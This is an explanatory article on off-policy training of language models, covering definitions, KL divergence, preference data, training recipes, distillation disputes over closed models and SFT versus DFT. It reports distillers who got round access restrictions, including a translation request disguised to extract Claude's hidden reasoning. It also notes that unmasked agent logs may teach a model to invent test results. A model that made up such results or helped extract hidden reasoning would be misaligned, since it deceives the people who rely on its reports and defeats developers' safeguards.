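# Off-policy learning for language models: training on demonstrations, preference pairs and teacher outputs

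## What makes a training example off-policy

Off-policy learning trains a language model on text that its current version did not write. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer medical questions better. It can train the chatbot to reproduce good answers written by doctors or a stronger model, which are off-policy data. Or it can let the chatbot answer the questions, grade the attempts and train on them straight away, in which case the attempts are on-policy data. Developers often use both kinds of training on the same model during post-training, the phase after the model has learned to predict enormous amounts of general text.

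The term "off-policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system learns which choices lead to good outcomes. In that field, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each available choice in each situation. A language model closely fits this definition.

### A response as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

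$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response in order. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the prompt is "What is 7 × 3?" and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" a probability of 0.9, and then "21" a probability of 0.8, the three-token response "It is 21" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. A different first token would have changed the probabilities of the tokens after it.

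*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the trajectory is the complete response. A trajectory sampled from a model is called a rollout. The prefix can serve as the state because it contains everything the model's next choice depends on. In reinforcement learning generally, the next state also depends on the environment, so the trajectory formula in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) includes a factor for how the environment responds to each action. When a model only writes text, that factor is 1, because the new prefix is always the old one plus the chosen token. The factor is needed again when the model uses tools, because text the model didn't choose, such as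 search results, enters the prefix.

A model's earlier token choices determine which prefixes it has to continue later. Zhao and colleagues separate two requirements for a good response: the model has to reach useful prefixes, and it has to give the right next token enough probability at each one. The combinations of prefix and token that the model produces often enough to matter make up its effective support. It matters who wrote the training text largely because text by someone else trains the model on that writer's prefixes, which the model might not reach on its own.

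### Reward and the policy gradient

A reward is a number that scores a trajectory. For a maths problem it might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not; for a chat response it might come from a separate model that predicts human approval. Reinforcement learning looks for weights that make the average reward $J(\theta)$ as high as possible, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move them:

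$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the probability of response $y$ fastest. The bracket before it scales the update and determines whether it raises or lowers that probability. The baseline $b$ is usually an average reward. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, then $b = 0.25$ and the bracket is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.

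The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ makes the formula on-policy, because it means the average is taken over responses sampled from the model with its current weights. The basic algorithm in Levine and colleagues therefore samples trajectories, scores them, updates the weights once and samples again. If the responses come from another source, the average no longer gives the gradient of $J$ unless the trainer weights each response by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than that source was (an importance weight). Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of training on outside text, uses the same $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ but gives every response a weight of 1, so it raises the probability of whatever the dataset contains.

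### Forward and reverse KL

To say how far one policy is from another, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. The order matters. Let $p$ be a teacher, meaning a model to copy from, and $q$ the student that learns from it. Then $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is the forward KL, an average over the teacher's choices, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the reverse KL, an average over the student's.

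Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "Hello" and "Hi". The teacher uses each half the time, while the student opens with "Hello" 99% of the time.

- Forward KL: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614
- Reverse KL: 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

If the teacher says "Hello" and "Hi" equally often and the student never says "Hi", the forward KL is infinite but the reverse KL is only 0.693. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for missing something the teacher does. If instead the teacher says "Hello" 99% of the time and the student uses each greeting half the time, the forward KL is 0.637 and the reverse KL is 1.614, because the student puts half its probability on a token the teacher rarely uses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes forward KL as mode-covering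 and reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that a student that minimises reverse KL can settle on one of the teacher's common outputs and ignore the rest.

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it can be estimated from text the teacher wrote, while reverse KL averages over the student's choices and needs text from the student. Forward KL therefore tends to go with off-policy training and reverse KL with on-policy training, as in *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. This pairing is customary but not required, because a trainer who has both models' probabilities can compute the KL in either direction at any prefix, whoever wrote it. An experiment that changes both the direction of the KL and the origin of the prefix cannot show which one made the difference.

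### The definition, and an older one

Zhao and colleagues call learning off-policy when it updates the model on trajectories "not sampled from its current policy". They list human demonstrations, preference data, verified solutions, a teacher's outputs and replayed traces from earlier versions of the model. Learning is on-policy when it uses new samples from the current model and feedback on those samples. The definition doesn't specify the loss function or who gives the feedback.

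Reinforcement learning has an older definition of off-policy, which does not always match the one based on where the data came from. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which generated the actions, from the target policy, which the algorithm learns about. Learning is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy otherwise. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which an agent has to walk to a goal and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent sometimes takes a random step in order to explore. Q-learning, the classic off-policy algorithm, estimates how good each step would be if all later steps were the best available, so it settles on the route along the edge even though the agent's random steps sometimes make it fall off. This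 could pass as on-policy learning if judged by where the data came from, since the agent generated all of it. By the older definition it is off-policy, because the behaviour includes random steps and the estimates concern a policy without them.

The definitions disagree in the opposite way about supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitates doctors' answers is learning off-policy by provenance, but the method makes no estimate about a separate target policy. One could fairly say that it learns about the doctors from the doctors' data. The lecture slides *On-policy vs. off-policy* use a stricter definition, in which an algorithm is off-policy if it reaches the *optimal* policy from off-policy data. Plain imitation doesn't meet this definition because it learns the policy it imitates, good or bad. The provenance definition is more useful for language models because it classifies imitation,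 preference training and reinforcement learning in the same way, by which process produced the text.

"Offline" means that the dataset is complete before training starts. This is a different property from being off-policy, though people often use the words interchangeably. Levine and colleagues contrast offline learning with classic off-policy learning, in which an agent keeps adding to a replay buffer of experience from all its earlier versions. In offline learning, somebody collects the data once, perhaps with a behaviour policy that is no longer known, and the learner has no contact with the world until deployment. Doctors' answers bought in advance are both off-policy and offline. A teacher model that answers new prompts throughout the student's training supplies off-policy data that is not offline. A fixed dataset sampled from the student's starting weights is offline, but it is on-policy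 only for the first update. Levine and colleagues point out that many algorithms can learn from off-policy data but cannot learn well from purely offline data. A learner that overrates an untried action cannot discover the mistake without trying it.

### Borderline cases

Answers that a model wrote last week are still on-policy if its weights haven't changed, because new samples would come from the same distribution. If training has continued, the answers are off-policy, and the degree depends on how much the model has changed. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy lag, which is the age of the data in weight updates, from policy drift, which is the distance between the distributions of the model that wrote the data and the model now in training.

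This case is common because many systems run reinforcement learning asynchronously. Some machines generate responses while others update the weights, so the responses arrive a few updates late. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports experiments that capped the lag of the training data, and early learning was slower when the cap was higher. But lag is an imperfect measure of drift. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied the interval at which the copy of the model that generates responses received new weights, and found that the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that interval. This is roughly what we would expect if the harm depended on how far the model moved in total, so that many small updates could be as harmful as a few large ones.

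Older responses can also look worse partly because they come from harder problems. In *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, fresh responses passed the checker 58.9% of the time and responses one version old passed 55.6% of the time. Within groups of equally difficult problems, the gap shrank to less than 0.6 points. Hard problems lead to long responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive, so more of the stale responses were to hard problems. The comparison measures the quality of responses one version old, not the effect of training on much older ones.

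Training on a model's own outputs can be on-policy even after they have been filtered. Suppose the model attempts a problem many times and a checker keeps only the correct attempts. If the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, each correct answer is four times as common in the filtered set as in the model's output. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model is then ln 4, or about 1.39 nats for the whole response, which is how far the model would move if it learned to imitate the filtered set perfectly. The first update on this set is still on-policy. Up to a scale factor for each prompt, it equals a policy gradient step with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and a baseline of zero, because the wrong answers then contribute nothing to the gradient. Later updates stay on-policy as long as the attempts are freshly sampled from the current model.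 Tajwar and colleagues classify such methods in the same way. They count sampling from the current model and then training on the best responses as on-policy sampling, but not picking the best responses from a stored dataset.

When a person edits a model's response, the edit changes the trajectory and makes the response off-policy from that point on. Suppose the model generates 200 tokens and an editor replaces one that had a probability of 0.6 with a correction that had a probability of 0.001. If the other tokens' probabilities stayed the same, the edited response would be 600 times less likely under the model than the original. The tokens before the edit are still on-policy, because the model sampled them and their prefixes are unchanged. The response is most off-policy at the corrected token, which the editor chose. The model sampled the later tokens after a different prefix, so their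 probabilities may also have dropped. If the model generates a new ending after the edit, those tokens are its own samples again, but they follow a prefix it would rarely have produced.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites human-made task data in its own words and then trains on the rewritten version. This brings the data closer to what the model would write on its own, but the data is still off-policy because the model could see the human answer while rewriting it. In training it sees only the question, and it might not have reached that answer from the question alone.

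On-policy data also becomes off-policy within a single batch. Suppose a trainer samples 256 responses at once and uses them 64 at a time. The first update is on-policy, but by the fourth, the responses come from a policy three updates old. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also describes this effect. Taking a second gradient step on the same responses is off-policy too, because the first step changed the model. Tajwar and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on an artificial task that rewarded short responses. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, eight steps on each batch did about as well as one. With plain imitation of the best of several samples, two steps beat one but many steps did harm. They attribute the difference to PPO ignoring responses on which the current policy has moved too far from the one that wrote them, whereas imitation keeps moving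 the model back towards that older policy. Hu and colleagues avoid the issue by making one update per batch and then discarding it.

A teacher's answer is off-policy by provenance even if it is word for word the one the student would have given. With the same loss, it affects the weights exactly as the student's own answer would, because the gradient depends only on the tokens and the current weights. The source of the answers matters only through which strings appear in the dataset and how often. If the teacher matched the student on just this one prompt, the dataset as a whole would still be off-policy, but if it matched the student's probabilities on every prompt, the KL would be zero in both directions and the label "off-policy" would have no consequences.

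In the last case, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines count this as on-policy. So do Zhao and colleagues, who classify distillation (training a student to match a teacher) as on-policy or off-policy depending on whose trajectories it uses. Even if the teacher is far better than the student or has the correct answer, the data is no more off-policy, because the prefixes are still the student's. If the trainer stores the scored responses and reuses them after further updates, they become off-policy like any other saved text.

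### A matter of degree

Under a strict definition, almost no training is on-policy. Developers usually sample responses with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, partly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* counts this discrepancy as part of the gap between policies, separate from staleness. The numerical routines in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* eliminate the difference by fixing the order of the sums. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) used a system that loads new weights while responses are still being generated, so the beginning of a long response may come from an older version of the model than the end. The paper calls such data "near on-policy".

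Harutyunyan and colleagues measure what they call "off-policy-ness". They add up the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities at each state and take the largest total. The result ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no action in common. The "Hello" and "Hi" pair above would score 0.98. They proved that their algorithm converges if it carries its estimates over a short enough stretch of recorded behaviour, and that the allowed stretch gets shorter as this number grows.

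For language models, Hu and colleagues use a measure that takes less computation. For each token in a stored response, they compare its probability when the model wrote it with its probability now, using the KL formula with two outcomes, "this token" and "any other". A token whose probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50 scores 0.020. They average the scores over the response and discard the whole response if the average exceeds a threshold. They recommend a default threshold of 0.05, though their own experiments used values between 0.001 and 0.01.

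A per-token average can be compared across responses of different lengths, but it can make a large gap look small. If the current model gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability 1% lower than the behaviour policy did, the whole response is about 23,000 times less likely under the current model.

A gap of the same size can matter much more in one task than in another. Tajwar and colleagues trained models with PPO on increasingly stale samples in two artificial tasks. Staler samples slowed learning when the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model seldom wrote, but made hardly any difference when it favoured responses of average length, which the model already wrote.

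## Where outside trajectories come from and when they are used

A developer that wants outside text can buy it from people, generate it with another model or keep what its own models wrote earlier. These sources differ in price, in how to check their quality and in the errors they tend to contain. Most of these differences appear in one small programming task, which is to write a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order.

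### What one record contains

A human demonstration is a prompt with a response, here the task and a function that a programmer wrote. The record doesn't include a rating of the response, so its quality depends on whom the developer hires and whether a second person reviews the work. Developers usually also delete near-duplicates and anything that overlaps with the tests they plan to use later. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that later chatbots followed, started from about 13,000 prompts. People are slow and expensive, they disagree about style, and they leave things out. For example, an experienced programmer may write the function without the reasoning a model would need to produce it.

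The record for a checked solution holds the task, a candidate function and the result of running tests on it, and the filter keeps whatever passes. Suppose the task is to remove duplicates from a list while preserving order, but every list in the tests is already in ascending order, like [1, 1, 2, 3]. A function that removes duplicates and then sorts the result passes every test, so it enters the dataset marked as correct, although it turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] instead of [3, 1].

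Filtering by correctness also skews the dataset towards easy problems. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem, one that it solves 90% of the time yields 7.2 correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. The harder problem yields no correct solutions about two times in three. Developers can reduce the imbalance by capping the number of solutions per problem and sampling more often on the hard ones.

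A preference pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. For the list task, the responses might be a fast function and a slow one that both work, which a pass-or-fail test couldn't rank. The label comes from a person or from a model acting as judge. Both tend to favour longer answers, and a model judge may also favour the answer shown first. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. They point out that if no pair contains an excellent response, nothing in the loss pushes the model directly towards one, however careful the labelling. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A developer with a fixed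 budget should probably spend most of it on the chosen responses, as long as the two responses in each pair still differ enough for the model to learn from them.

A teacher output is like a demonstration written by a model, often with its reasoning before the answer. Because the teacher can answer the same prompt many times, developers can filter strictly, for example by keeping only functions that pass the tests and dropping refusals and responses in which the teacher gives its own name. Good reasoning is harder to get, because commercial developers often hide it. The AI company Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of what its Claude models write while thinking, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Outsiders may therefore ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing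 distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response. Such reconstructions can be fluent but leave out the false starts and checks that led to the answer. A teacher's text may also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading it.

An agent log records a model using tools to do a task. For the list task, an agent might open a file, write the function, run the tests, read the error message and correct the code. The log alternates between the agent's text and the tools' output, and it usually ends with an outcome, such as whether the tests passed. The trainer has to mask the tools' output, which means leaving it out of the loss. Suppose the agent wrote 1,200 of a log's 10,000 tokens. Without a mask, 88% of the tokens the model learns to reproduce are tool output, such as file contents and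 error messages, and it may learn to invent a test result instead of running the test. If the mask also covers the agent's tool calls, the model doesn't learn to make them.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that broke, devotes a chapter to a masking bug that "silently kills" supervised fine-tuning. The book's pipeline for a web agent converts Claude's trajectories into training data, makes preference pairs from guardrail verdicts, and then has the agent practise in a live browser. Filtering logs by outcome alone also keeps the mistakes in successful runs. If an agent tried three wrong files before finding the right one, the run passes the filter, and imitation makes the wrong attempts more likely as well as the right one.

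A saved output from an earlier checkpoint needs a more detailed record than other outside data. Besides the prompt, response and reward, the record should include which checkpoint produced the output and the probability it gave each token. Without those probabilities, a trainer can't compute importance weights unless they run the old checkpoint again. Trainers usually filter these records by age or by distance from the current model. Even a correct record can stop being useful. If the model now writes a list function correctly every time, another correct copy teaches it almost nothing.

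### From prompts to pairs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, documented the whole process for Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024. The preference set for the smaller version of Tülu 3 had about 271,000 prompts. Some came from the earlier supervised stage, and others were new, including real users' questions and instructions with added constraints, such as a word limit. Ai2 removed training data that overlapped heavily with its evaluation questions, because a model that has seen the questions can score well without having learned much.

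For each prompt, several models wrote responses, including the Tülu model after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the text was therefore close to what the model in training would write, while the rest came from unrelated models. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed the instructions. The response with the highest average score became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. The finished record keeps only the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which is better.

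The judging cost about $10,000, or a little under four cents a prompt. An annotator who earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each comparison would cost $1 a pair, or $271,000 for the set, not including the cost of checking annotators against each other. The saving explains why model judges spread so quickly. But every label in the set reflects one model's biases, whereas a group of annotators would at least make different mistakes.

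Ai2's next major recipe, Olmo 3 from late 2025, reduced the work of labelling further. For much of its preference data, Ai2 took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a much smaller one of the same family, assuming that the larger model's response was better. Such pairs can be useful even when both models are weak. No judge has to compare the responses, so the remaining work is generating them. The label is wrong whenever the small model gives the better answer, which must happen more often on easy prompts than on hard ones.

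### Preparing data once or sampling at every update

A stored dataset can be used in many training runs. Developers usually train more than once, trying different learning rates, data mixtures and model sizes. If Ai2 used its $10,000 of judgements in twenty runs, the judgements would cost $500 per run. If it instead sampled new responses in every run and used GPT-4o to score the same number of them, the judging alone would cost $200,000.

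Fresh sampling is more practical in mathematics and programming than in open-ended chat, because a test suite or a comparison with a known answer can check a response with very little computation. Most of the computation then goes into generating the responses. Generation is slow because a model has to write its tokens one after another, whereas a trainer can process all the tokens of a stored response at once. Verma describes the published frontier of reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards as a 32-billion-parameter model, dozens of graphics cards and two weeks of running time. For agents, every new attempt also requires a working browser or a fresh copy of the software project, while a stored log takes up only disk space.

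Stored data can become less relevant as the model changes during training. By the end, the model may make mistakes that the dataset doesn't cover and no longer make some that it corrects. Many developers compromise by collecting data in rounds. Meta's Llama 3 went through six, according to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). In each round, Meta sampled several responses to every prompt, used a reward model to keep the best, and ran supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The best models from one round generated the responses for the next, so the data was nearly on-policy at the start of a round and less so by the end.

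Sometimes a developer has to train off-policy, regardless of cost. To train a student on its own responses with a teacher's token-by-token feedback, the developer needs the probability that the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote. Someone who owns both models can compute it. A customer who rents access to a closed model typically receives text, perhaps with probabilities for a few likely tokens, and the text is enough for supervised fine-tuning. Much of the training that outsiders do on closed models' outputs is off-policy for this reason.

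### The order of stages

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the trainer samples 16, the chance of at least one success is only 1.6%. When all 16 fail, every reward equals the average of zero, so the update does nothing. Demonstrations can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work by exposing the model to behaviour it "would not yet reliably generate on its own", as Zhao and colleagues put it. This step isn't always necessary, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only been pretrained. It then used R1-Zero's reasoning to help start training its main model, R1 (January 2025), whose recipe does begin with a supervised stage.

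Lambert and Timbers trace training recipes from 2022 to June 2026. InstructGPT was trained in a single sequence of supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, reward-model training on human comparisons, and PPO. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. R1 alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a supervised stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second supervised stage on filtered samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The table gives the order of stages in the 2026 recipes, where "specialist" means a copy of the model trained for one domain, such as mathematics or programming.

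| Model (2026) | Order of stages | Where outside text enters |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi, January) | Supervised; about six specialists; on-policy distillation into one student | First stage |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, January) | Supervised on text; reinforcement on text and images together | First stage |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, February) | Supervised; reinforcement for reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use, with distillation between stages | First stage |
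| DeepSeek V4 (April) | More than ten specialists; on-policy distillation into one student | Training of the specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, June) | Supervised; on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists, in two rounds | First stage |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, June) | Three specialists by reinforcement; supervised on their written solutions; more reinforcement | Middle stage |

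None of these outlines includes a separate stage for training on preference pairs, which was standard in the open recipes of 2024. The outlines are short, though, and Xiaomi trained its specialists with older recipes that may well have included such a stage.

Specialists became popular because training on mathematics, programming and agent tasks in a single run of reinforcement learning eventually improves one skill while weakening another. Separate teams can also train separate specialists. Developers then combine the specialists into a final model, but they differ on which model writes the training text. Microsoft had the specialists write solutions and trained the final model to imitate them, which is off-policy. Xiaomi, Nvidia and DeepSeek had the final model write and the specialists score its tokens, which is on-policy. DeepSeek had earlier used an off-policy method for V3.2, in December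 2025, distilling six specialists through supervised fine-tuning before running reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. It switched to on-policy distillation four months later for V4. The number of specialists and the model itself changed at the same time, so the switch alone doesn't show which method is better.

### Permission to train on another model's outputs

Developers of closed models generally let customers use the output for most purposes but forbid them to train competing models on it. OpenAI's terms of use have contained such a ban for years. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that uses Claude through an intermediary breaks a regional restriction as well. Open-weight developers are often more permissive. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to use it for distillation.

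In 2026 these terms became the subject of an international dispute. Just Security recounts that in February OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the number of prompts in the Tülu 3 preference set and MiniMax's is 48 times that number, but these totals are hard to interpret without knowing what each exchange produced.

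The alleged use also went beyond copying answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric, as a reward model would. If DeepSeek's current model had just written those responses, training on the grades would be on-policy. Anthropic also said that some campaigns sought tasks for reinforcement learning. Claude would then supply the prompts, and the new model would write its own attempts. The accusation of "distillation" covers all of these uses, but only training on Claude's own answers is off-policy learning from a teacher.

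The alleged numbers grew during the year. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, and Сизов gives Alibaba's share as 151 million between May and July. One request in the report was disguised as a translation job and asked Claude to translate its preceding working memory into Japanese. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Such conversations make good prompts because they show what real users ask, but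 passing them on gives private text to another company.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory that names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*) and said it had interrupted the campaign (Erard, 2026, *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA*).

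Responding to rumours on 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's business with companies, denied that the new Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its improvement to original changes to the architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball, a critic of K3 at OpenAI, conceded that distillation alone could not have produced its performance. Within days the Trump administration had accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology, but researchers saw a lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, was published in June.

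China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. The statement as reported didn't address the proxy accounts. Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate. The two sides disagree about whether the Chinese companies obtained the outputs by deception, and about how much of the resulting models' ability came from those outputs.

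The evidence on both questions is incomplete. Anthropic said it had attributed its February cases with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but its post includes no logs that an outsider could check. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both were released after that period, and long after R1. They could have contributed to later models in the V3 line, such as V3.2, but the agencies don't say so. Even if a campaign were proven, the second question would remain open, because exchange counts don't show how much a company trained on the answers or what the model would have learned without them.

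The advisory also recommends that US companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less. It reports that some Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Anyone who collects a closed model's answers without permission now has to consider that its owner may have made some of them worse on purpose.

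## Imitating demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning

Whatever the source of their demonstrations, developers usually train on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no reward and no samples from the model being trained. Since August 2025, several papers have argued that the SFT loss makes models generalise poorly and that a small change to it can help.

### The loss and its gradient

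The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. SFT minimises the negative of that sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the demonstration and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. If the demonstration is "It is 21" and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 1.02. Averaged over many demonstrations, this loss equals the forward KL from the demonstrator to the model plus a constant that training can't change. During training, the model predicts each token only from the demonstrator's prefix, so small errors may build up when it later has to continue its own text.

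A language model first gives every token $a$ a score $z_a$, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The loss on a target token $y$ is therefore $-z_y+\log\sum_b e^{z_b}$, and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a}=\pi(a)-\mathbf{1}[a=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. For the target, the gradient is the predicted probability minus one. For any other token it is simply the predicted probability. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the target's score rises and the others fall.

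Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", the demonstration continues with "Canberra", and the only other tokens are "Sydney" and "Melbourne". If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, in that order, a gradient step of size 1 on their scores changes the scores by +0.10, −0.08 and −0.02. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 90% to 91.4%.

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" 1%, "Sydney" 90% and "Melbourne" 9%. The same step changes the scores by +0.99, −0.90 and −0.09, and "Canberra" rises to 5.7%. "Sydney" falls to 77%, and "Melbourne" rises to 17% although nobody demonstrated it, because its score fell much less than that of "Sydney". Two more steps bring "Canberra" to about 50%. Real training adjusts weights that all tokens share, in much smaller steps, but it also tends to change the scores most where the model gave the demonstrated token the lowest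 probability.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\log P(y^*)=\sum_{y}P(y)\times\frac{r(y)}{P(y)}\times\nabla_\theta\log P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the model's probability of the complete response $y$, and $r(y)$ is 1 if $y$ is the demonstration $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because the first $P(y)$ cancels the one in the denominator and $r(y)$ removes every response except $y^*$. The first $P(y)$ also makes the sum an average over what the model would write. The right-hand side therefore has the form of a policy gradient with reward $r(y)/P(y)$.

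Wu and colleagues blame this division for SFT's poor generalisation. When the model finds a demonstration unlikely, they argue, the weight becomes very large, training becomes unstable and the model overfits to rare examples. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. In effect, the model then maximises the probability of each target token instead of its logarithm. The target's score now moves by $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability. In the Australian example, one step has these results:

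| Loss | "Canberra" starts at 90% | "Canberra" starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.4% | 5.7% |
| DFT | 91.3% | 1.02% |

The derivation uses the probability of a whole response, which is extremely small for long text. When Wu and colleagues weighted by that probability, a small maths model scored 15.75%, slightly below its 15.92% before fine-tuning. Weighting token by token gave 31.58%, so the version that works differs from the one they derived. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that it also isn't fully on-policy, because the prefixes still come from the demonstrator.

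### Results on mathematics and code

The main experiment trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of test problems, over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
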